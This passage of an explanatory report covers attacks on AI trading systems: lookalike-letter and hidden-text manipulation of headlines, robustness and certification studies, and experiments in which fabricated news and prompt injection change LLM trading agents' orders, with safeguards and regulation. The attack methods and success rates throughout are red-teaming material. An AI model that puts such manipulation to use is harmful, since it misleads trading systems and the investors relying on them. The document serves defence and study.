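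In an experiment on financial text by Balakrishnan and colleagues, training BERT on heavily misspelt sentences lowered its F1 score on clean ones by 3.5 points. The drop might be smaller with fewer misspellings. The experiment does not show how well such training protects the model.

### Reading bytes instead of word fragments

A byte-level model processes each byte separately instead of joining bytes into longer tokens. When a Cyrillic letter replaces the last letter of "Tesla", the model still receives the same bytes for "Tesl", but it has to learn that the new bytes can stand for an "a".

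Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025), in *TokSuite*, isolated the effect of the tokenizer. They trained 14 models with about a billion parameters each, using the same architecture, training data and number of steps, but a different tokenizer for each. They then asked basic questions, such as the capital of France, in original and altered wording. The English set had 40 questions, each with several altered versions. They measured

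relative drop = (accuracy on original questions − accuracy on altered questions) ÷ accuracy on original questions

A fall from 80% to 68%, for example, is a relative drop of 15%. The table gives some of the results for English.

| Tokenizer | Spelling and grammar errors | Noise, including typos and lookalikes | Decorative Unicode letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByT5, which uses single bytes | 4% | 14% | 53% |
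| GPT-4o, byte-level with longer tokens | 8% | 16% | 55% |
| mBERT, a multilingual BERT with word pieces | 11% | 18% | 61% |
| XGLM, which applies NFKC first | 10% | 12% | 11% |
| Average of all 14 | 11% | 15% | 53% |

Reading text as single bytes helped ByT5 with spelling errors but hardly at all with noise, where it was only one point better than average. The noise category mixes lookalikes with other errors, so the result for lookalikes alone could be different. The largest advantage in the table comes from normalisation, which turned most decorative letters back into ordinary ones before XGLM processed them. NFKC normalisation would not turn a Cyrillic lookalike into its Latin counterpart.

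Making the model larger helped only a little. Altıntaş and colleagues trained versions with 300 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters using the same tokenizer, and the average drops were 26%, 26% and 22%. The main exception was noise, where size helped more, which fits with 4o handling altered company names better than the smaller 4o-mini.

Splitting text into single bytes also produces more tokens. In the multilingual training data, 100 billion tokens covered about 100 gigabytes of text for ByT5 and 471 for Gemma-2, so ByT5 needed almost five times as many tokens for the same text. The extra computation is a burden for long documents but tolerable for headlines, since the Nvidia headline is only 64 bytes long.

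Newer designs try to recover the lost speed by learning to group bytes into larger chunks. *Adaptive Targeted Dynamic Chunking for Tokenization-Free Hierarchical Model* (2026) compared such a model with a token-based Llama 3.2 on HellaSwag, a test in which models choose the most plausible of four endings to a passage. When the text was all in capitals, the 1.3-billion-parameter byte-level model got 39.7% right. Llama got 29.6% right, not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

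Neither study used financial text. A firm that wanted a byte-level tokenizer would have to train a new model, because FinBERT's vectors correspond to the tokens in its existing vocabulary.

### Proving that a label cannot change

A model that withstands every known attack may still fail against a new one. Certified robustness is a stronger assurance: a proof that no change within a stated limit alters the model's label for a particular text. The limit is often a maximum Levenshtein distance, which is the fewest characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into another.

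Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, developed such a proof for a small neural network that reads single characters. The network gives every label a score, and the margin is the gap between the two highest scores. They built the network so that changing one character can change the margin by no more than a known amount. This gives

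certified changes = margin ÷ largest possible effect of one change, rounded down

They tested it on AG-News, a collection of news stories that the network sorts by topic, and on SST-2, a collection of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative.

| Share of texts | AG-News | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct label without changes | 74.8% | 69.7% |
| Correct label, with proof against one change | 38.8% | 18.7% |
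| Correct label, with proof against two changes | 13.9% | 1.8% |

The proof is cautious, so it can fail to certify texts that are in fact robust. When the researchers tried every possible single change to the AG-News texts, up to 85,686 versions of each, 62.1% of the texts kept their correct label in every version. That check took about 29 seconds per text, while the proof took a hundredth of a second.

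The main drawback is lower accuracy on ordinary text. In a separate test on SST-2, the same kind of network got 86.1% right with normal training and 65.6% when built to provide certificates. Always giving the same answer would have scored 55.7%. Shorter texts were also harder to certify. The SST-2 sentences with a certificate averaged 127 characters and those without one averaged 98, while the Nvidia headline has only 64. The method doesn't yet cover transformers, the type of network behind FinBERT and GPT models, partly because a tokenizer converts the characters into tokens before they reach the network.

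### What one certified change means for "Alphabet"

Suppose the network labels the headline "Alphabet profit rises" positive with a margin of 1.7, and changing one character can lower the margin by at most 1 (both numbers are invented). The margin is still at least 0.7 after one change, so the certificate covers one change.

The study's attack replaced four of the eight letters in "Alphabet" with Cyrillic letters. Four changes could lower the margin to 1.7 − 4 = −2.3, so the proof no longer rules out a different label. The label may well stay the same anyway, since the company's name carries little of the tone. The one-change certificate can't be applied four times, because it covers only the original headline. After the first change, the margin may be only 0.7, which is too small to certify a second.

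A margin above 4 would cover the attack, but it would also cover "Alphabet profit falls", which differs from the original by four letters. A network with that certificate would have to classify both headlines as positive. Even a single change can reverse the news, as when "now profitable" becomes "not profitable". So for some headlines, a sentiment model should not be certified against every possible set of four changes.

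A narrower limit avoids this conflict. An earlier method allowed letters to be replaced only by neighbouring keys on the keyboard, which left at most 722 versions of an AG-News text instead of 85,686. For lookalikes, converting them back to ordinary letters before the text reaches the model gives an even simpler guarantee. If the attacker uses only listed lookalikes, the model receives the same text as it would without the attack and gives the same answer, however many letters the attacker replaced.

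### Certificates by majority vote

Randomized smoothing can provide certificates for larger models. A program makes many random variants of a text, has the model classify each one, and returns the most common label. *CluCERT* (2025) describes a version that replaces random words with similar ones, and *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) describes one that deletes random tokens.

Deletion works because some variants lose the very token that the attacker changed, and those variants are the same as they would have been without the attack. If the attacker replaces one token, the original label keeps at least

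guaranteed vote share = original vote share − (1 − deletion rate)

One letter can change several tokens, though. In the earlier example, a Cyrillic letter turned "Tesla" from one token into three, which counts as one replaced token and two added ones. The deletion rate stays the same if it doesn't depend on the headline's length, and the guarantee becomes

guaranteed vote share = (deletion rate)² × (original vote share − 1 + deletion rate)

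The table applies both formulas to an 11-token headline whose original label wins 95% of the votes (an invented figure). The label is safe if its guaranteed share is above 50%.

| Deletion rate | Average number of tokens left | One replaced token | One Cyrillic letter in "Tesla" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.5 | 45% | 11% |
| 70% | 3.3 | 65% | 32% |
| 90% | 1.1 | 85% | 69% |

Only the 90% rate covers the Cyrillic letter, and it leaves the model about one token to read. With so little text, a real headline would be unlikely to get 95% of the votes. Longer texts can lose most of their tokens and still have a clear tone.

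Huang and colleagues therefore delete more from long texts than from short ones. They tested this with RoBERTa on restaurant and other business reviews, film reviews, spam and unreliable news, but not on financial sentiment. On average, their certificates covered over 50% more token changes than those of earlier methods. Accuracy on unaltered text was at most 2% lower than that of other certified models, but this figure doesn't show how their model compares with an ordinary RoBERTa. They also report that the typical certificate covers up to 30 orders of magnitude more altered texts. Each further token change multiplies the number of possible texts by millions, so this may amount to only four or five more changes.

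The method needs 1,000 model runs for a label and 4,000 for a certificate. At 400 texts a second, FinBERT would take 2.5 seconds to label one headline and another 10 seconds to certify it. A system that trades once a day could do this for a few stocks, but one that trades within seconds of the news could not. For large models that write text, *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* says certification has received comparatively little study.

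### A robust score for a lost headline

A perfect sentiment classifier would not have protected the FinBERT version from lookalike letters. A correct score has no effect if the system cannot match the headline to a company, so the matching step needs its own protection. Developers can train or certify a matching model with the same methods, using companies as the labels instead of positive and negative. Similar names limit how robust the matching model can be, because a model that ignored every one-letter change could not distinguish Visa from Vista.

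### Why confidence is a poor alarm

An operator can't rely on low confidence to reveal that a model has been misled. In the comparison of the ten models, hidden text raised O3's average confidence by 0.31. It also raised the confidence of four other general-purpose models and lowered no model's by more than 0.08.

A phrase about losses and layoffs is clearer than many real headlines, so a sentiment model can reasonably label it negative with high confidence. That confidence doesn't indicate whether the text is genuine.

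A confidence filter can even make matters worse. Suppose a system ignores scores with a confidence below 0.6, and O3 scores a genuine headline with a confidence of 0.5, so the system ignores it. If hidden text raises the confidence by 0.31, the altered headline passes the filter at 0.81 with the wrong score. The operator can't check for the rise because they don't have the unaltered headline to compare.

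The filter would have nothing to check if an attacker used lookalike letters in a headline. The study's matching prompt asked for a ticker or "unrecognized", with no confidence value, and a headline that the system fails to match never gets a sentiment score.

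## What protects the trade when the text cannot be trusted?

Character cleaning and robust training help a model read a headline correctly, but they don't show whether the headline is true. Suppose someone publishes the invented headline "Tesla halts all production" in ordinary Latin letters. A check for mixed alphabets finds nothing, the system matches the headline to Tesla, and a good sentiment model scores it as very negative. The system then makes a bad trade even though it read the text correctly. Protection has to come from outside the model, for example from checking the headline against other reports or from limits on the order.

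### Fabricated news and injected instructions

*Fake News, Real Crashes* compares prompt injection, which puts instructions for the model in the text, with fabricated news, which contains only false information of the kind the agent is supposed to use.

The agent in the main tests called GPT-4o-mini once per decision. It received prices, technical indicators (figures calculated from past prices and volumes) and a news feed, and it returned buy, sell or hold and a number of shares. The researchers added one piece of text to the feed and counted the attack as a success if the action or the number of shares changed. The success rates given earlier, 62% for fabricated news and 14% for prompt injection, come from this comparison. A quarter of the injection attempts targeted tools that this agent did not have, and excluding those attempts raises the injection rate to 16%.

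The researchers also reran the agent 150 times without adding anything, and no decision changed, so random variation in the model's answers cannot explain the results. They acknowledge that this control does not show how often harmless added text would change a decision.

The 62% partly measures how strongly the agent responds to news. If the same reports had been true, many of the changed orders would have been correct. An agent that ignored all news would have an attack success rate of zero, but it could not trade on news.

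In one test, the researchers removed either the reference to an official source or the urgent wording from a fabricated report. Its success rate fell from 100% to 0%, although the central claim stayed the same. The agent apparently relied on signs of credibility that it could not check. This evidence is thin, because the researchers tested each report on a single stock, with five runs per wording. Genuine breaking news has the same signs, so a filter that removed them would also hide real events from the agent.

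Larger models were only partly better. In a smaller test on five stocks, GPT-4o rejected all the invented technical indicators, probably because the real ones in its prompt contradicted them, but it still acted on 93% of the false reports about companies. GPT-5 acted on 43% of those reports and 60% of the invented indicators. A model can check a claim against the rest of its prompt, but a false report of an arrest may not contradict anything there.

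### False news and false prices in TradeTrap

In *TradeTrap*, Yan, Mei and colleagues (2025) followed two agents through a month of simulated trading. Each started with $5,000 and could trade about 100 Nasdaq stocks without fees. One chose its own tools and steps, while the other followed a fixed sequence of analysis, decision and order.

The flexible agent gained 7.8% without news, 11.6% with genuine news and 5.3% with fabricated news of crises and breakthroughs. The fixed-sequence agent gained 5.8% with the fabricated news. Yan and colleagues conclude that its structure partly protected it, but their results don't establish this because they report no run of that agent with genuine news. In the paper's other experiments, it gained only about 1% without an attack. It also kept an average of 27% of its money invested during the false-news test, so less of its money was at risk.

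In another test, a compromised data tool supplied false prices as well as false news. It showed Microsoft at $200 and Apple at $100, falls of about 60%. The flexible agent spent 78% of its cash on the two stocks, then sold everything when the tool showed a recovery the next day. On the third day, it made its decision as if it still held nine Apple shares that it had already sold. A second price feed would have exposed the false crash, but comparing the news with the prices would not have, because both came through the same tool.

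TradeTrap also reports results for "prompt injection", but uses the term to mean editing the agent's own instructions. An outsider who can only publish text cannot do that, so those results are not comparable with the 14% above.

### Five safeguards outside the model

The table lists five safeguards that a firm could add around the model. None seems to have a published test in a trading system under attack, although one experiment tested a weaker safeguard similar to the second.

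| Safeguard | Error it can catch | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Record each headline's source and original form | Hidden text and altered letters, often only after the trade | Storage |
| Require a second independent source | A false report from one outlet | Delay, and missed exclusive stories |
| Limit the trade that one story can cause | None, but it reduces the loss from a wrong purchase or short sale | Smaller gains from genuine news |
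| Hold orders when text is flagged | Any error that the check detects | Late or missed trades |
| Review unmatched headlines | Altered company names | Staff time |

Rizvani and colleagues recommend that vendors store each headline's raw code and a copy of how it looks on screen, and record where and when they obtained it. If one headline turns out to be altered, the firm can then check everything else that came through the same channel. *Fake News, Real Crashes* proposes a stricter rule, that a system should act only on claims a company has verifiably issued, such as those in a filing in the SEC's public database. This rule would have blocked the fake Emulex announcement. However, it would also block a journalist's accurate report of something the company has not yet announced, and it would not block false statements that a company issues under its own name.

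Academic designs rarely check sources this thoroughly. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) reviewed 15 trading agents. According to *Fake News, Real Crashes*, by the same researchers, none of the 15 both verified a news item's source and compared the item with other outlets' coverage.

Requiring a second source does little harm to a system that trades once a day, but one that trades within seconds would lose most of its advantage. The rule can also help an attacker. Suppose a system buys only when two outlets report good news about a company, and exactly two report good news about Nvidia. An attacker who puts a lookalike letter into "Nvidia" in one headline makes the story appear to have a single source, which blocks the purchase. Without the rule, the system could still have bought based on the other headline. The system should therefore clean and match headlines before it counts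 sources.

The closest published test used several models but only one feed. In *Fake News, Real Crashes*, three analyst models assessed the feed from different angles, another model combined their assessments, and a trader model acted on the result. Fabricated news changed 9% of decisions, compared with 75% for a single agent in the same experiment. When the analysts debated instead, the figure was 74%, because the debate turned one false claim into an apparent consensus. *TrustTrade* (2026) also combines several agents' assessments, scoring each for credibility, and reports more consistent decisions on data from early 2024. But consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy, since agents that read copies of the same false story may also agree.

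Limiting how much a trading system can buy based on one unverified story does not stop the attack, but it reduces the victim's loss. In *Fake News, Real Crashes*, a fabricated positive story led the agent to buy about $16,000 of shares, roughly 80% of the $20,000 it could spend. With a $2,000 limit, the firm would lose $100 instead of $800 if the share then fell 5%. It would also earn only $100 instead of $800 if the story were true and the share rose 5%. The limit does not help when lookalike letters prevent a purchase.

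The limit should use the broker's record of the firm's holdings, because an agent's own record can be wrong. In one TradeTrap experiment, the researchers made the fixed-sequence agent's records show shares it no longer held. The agent kept selling, built up short positions that averaged more than six times its capital, and lost 61%.

Rizvani and colleagues suggest that a system could block trades when it detects altered news. If it blocked every such trade, an attacker could stop a purchase by making a headline look suspicious. Under a narrower rule, the system would calculate the order with and without the flagged headline and hold the order only if the results differ. In the invented example from the first section, removing one headline cancels the purchase if the signal starts at 0.048, so that order would wait for a person to review it. An order with a signal of 0.060 could go ahead.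 Delaying a sale can be riskier than delaying a purchase, because the firm keeps a share that may be falling in price.

The most direct safeguard against lookalike letters in company names is to have a person review the headlines that the system cannot match to a company. In the study's backtest, the FinBERT version received about 14 headlines a day and failed to match about 10% of them without an attack, so a person would have one or two to review on an ordinary day. Nearly all headlines with lookalike letters would also reach the reviewer. The altered name would look normal on the screen, but a readable company name in an unmatched headline is a warning sign. At the same 10% rate, a firm that receives 10,000 headlines a day would have about 1,000 to review. It could start with those that carry a vendor's code for a company it trades. This review would miss hidden text, because the system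 still matches those headlines.

### What trading rules already require

MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment services, defines algorithmic trading as trading in which an algorithm automatically determines individual parameters of an order, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading* (2026). The definition excludes software that only routes orders or processes completed trades. An EU investment firm that ran a system like the one in the study would therefore be covered. More detailed EU rules, known as RTS 6, require firms to apply limits on the price, value and volume of orders before the orders reach the market.

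In February 2026, the EU's markets regulator, ESMA (2026), published guidance for national supervisors on these controls and on testing, governance and outsourcing. Macfarlanes' *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence ESMA supervisory briefing* explains that the guidance is not binding and that neither MiFID II nor RTS 6 explicitly mentions AI. Supervisors still expect firms to consider how AI influences their algorithms in their annual self-assessments.

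In the United States, SEC Rule 15c3-5 requires brokers with market access to control the financial risks of the orders they send. FINRA, which oversees brokers, expects firms to set limits that suit their business and to review trades afterward for signs of manipulation, according to ACA Global's *FINRA Releases 2026 Oversight Report Highlighting AI, Cybersecurity, and Compliance Risks*. FindKnowDo's *FINRA Highlights Compliance Focus for 2026* reports that some firms had set unreasonable capital and credit limits.

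These controls could have stopped the runaway short selling in TradeTrap. They are much less useful against a misread headline, because the resulting order usually has a normal size and price. If the error prevents a purchase, the controls have no order to check.

FINRA's latest oversight report has a new section on generative AI. According to Sidley's *FINRA Issues 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), the report calls for continuing human monitoring of model outputs and suggests that firms may need to track autonomous agents' actions and restrict their access to systems. This could support a review of unmatched headlines, but no EU or US trading rule seems to require one specifically. The rules for agents sold to the public are also unsettled. Jarvis (2026) reports in *Dem Lawmakers Probe SEC On Brokerage AI Agents* that Democratic members of a House committee asked the SEC in June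 to explain its approach to these agents.

### How much real news does a defence stop?

A filter that blocks every headline reduces the attack success rate to zero, so any test of a defence must also measure its false-alarm rate, the share of genuine headlines it blocks.

If a firm receives 10,000 genuine headlines a day, a filter with a 1% false-alarm rate will stop 100 of them. If the day's feed also contains two altered headlines and the filter catches both, only 2 of the 102 alarms are correct. Staff who see so few real cases may stop checking the alarms carefully.

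Most filters have an adjustable threshold. A stricter threshold catches more attacks but also stops more genuine news, so two filters are comparable only at the same false-alarm rate. The table compares two filters using invented results.

| Filter and setting | Altered headlines that get through | Genuine headlines stopped per day |
|---|---|---|
| A, strict | 5% | 500 |
| A, relaxed | 30% | 100 |
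| B | 20% | 100 |

Filter A looks better if its developer reports only the strict setting and the 5% figure, but B is better for a firm that can tolerate 100 false alarms a day. *Fake News, Real Crashes* therefore recommends reporting attack success across a range of false-alarm rates, so that readers can compare defences at the same rate.

A filter with a low overall false-alarm rate can still block much of the most valuable news. If 200 of the 10,000 headlines are urgent breaking news and all 100 false alarms are among them, the filter blocks half of the breaking news even though its overall false-alarm rate is 1%. This could realistically happen because urgent wording and official sources appear in both genuine and fabricated reports. A useful test would measure the false-alarm rate for breaking news separately.

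If the design with three analysts and a combined assessment discounts a false report of an arrest, it may discount a true one too. The paper gives the design's false-alarm rate as about 0%, because its decisions without an attack matched the single agent's on all eight stocks tested. With only eight cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 31% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). Those decisions also don't show how the design handles genuine shocking news.

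A test can also make a vulnerable system look safe if it labels the false news as an attack. Text that the researchers labelled as adversarial never changed the decisions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, but the same text changed 46% of them when it appeared as an ordinary headline at the top of the feed.

### Why profit does not reveal an attack

After one day of headlines altered with lookalike letters, the FinBERT version in the study still gained about 15.6% on average. An operator would see a respectable profit and would not know that the system could have earned 19.2%.

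Ordinary market movements would also hide the difference. Suppose the strategy's annual returns have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points (an invented figure), which is about 16 points over fourteen months. The average loss of 3.7 points is less than a quarter of that, so an investor could not tell from a single result whether the cause was an attack or slightly bad luck.

An attack can even increase profit while adding risk. *Fake News, Real Crashes* simulated two months of trading in accounts that started with $10,000. Repeated false good news left the accounts an average of $1,309 better off than without the attack, with much of the gain coming from one stock, Micron. The attack also increased the largest fall in the accounts' value by an average of 7.9 percentage points. When Yan and colleagues hid some of the flexible agent's holdings from it, its return rose from 7.8% to 9.8%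 because it kept buying a rising share, taking much more risk than its operator intended.

Comparing inputs and decisions gives better evidence of a problem than profit does. For example, when lookalike letters kept all nine Nvidia headlines from being matched, an alert for a sudden drop in matches would have pointed to the problem that day.

A firm can also replay past decisions if it has kept the original headlines, the text the model received, the model's answers and the resulting orders. If a new cleaning method changes an old headline, the firm can rerun that day's decision and see whether the order changes too. This is straightforward with FinBERT, which normally gives the same text the same score. Agents are harder to check, and FINRA has warned that their multi-step reasoning can be difficult to reconstruct after an incident, according to Sheppard Mullin's *FINRA Highlights Supervisory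 Risks And Use Cases For Agentic AI* (2026).

A replay with cleaner text cannot expose a false story written in ordinary letters. To find past trades that depended on such a story, the firm can check them against the corrections and withdrawals that Reuters marks in its feed.
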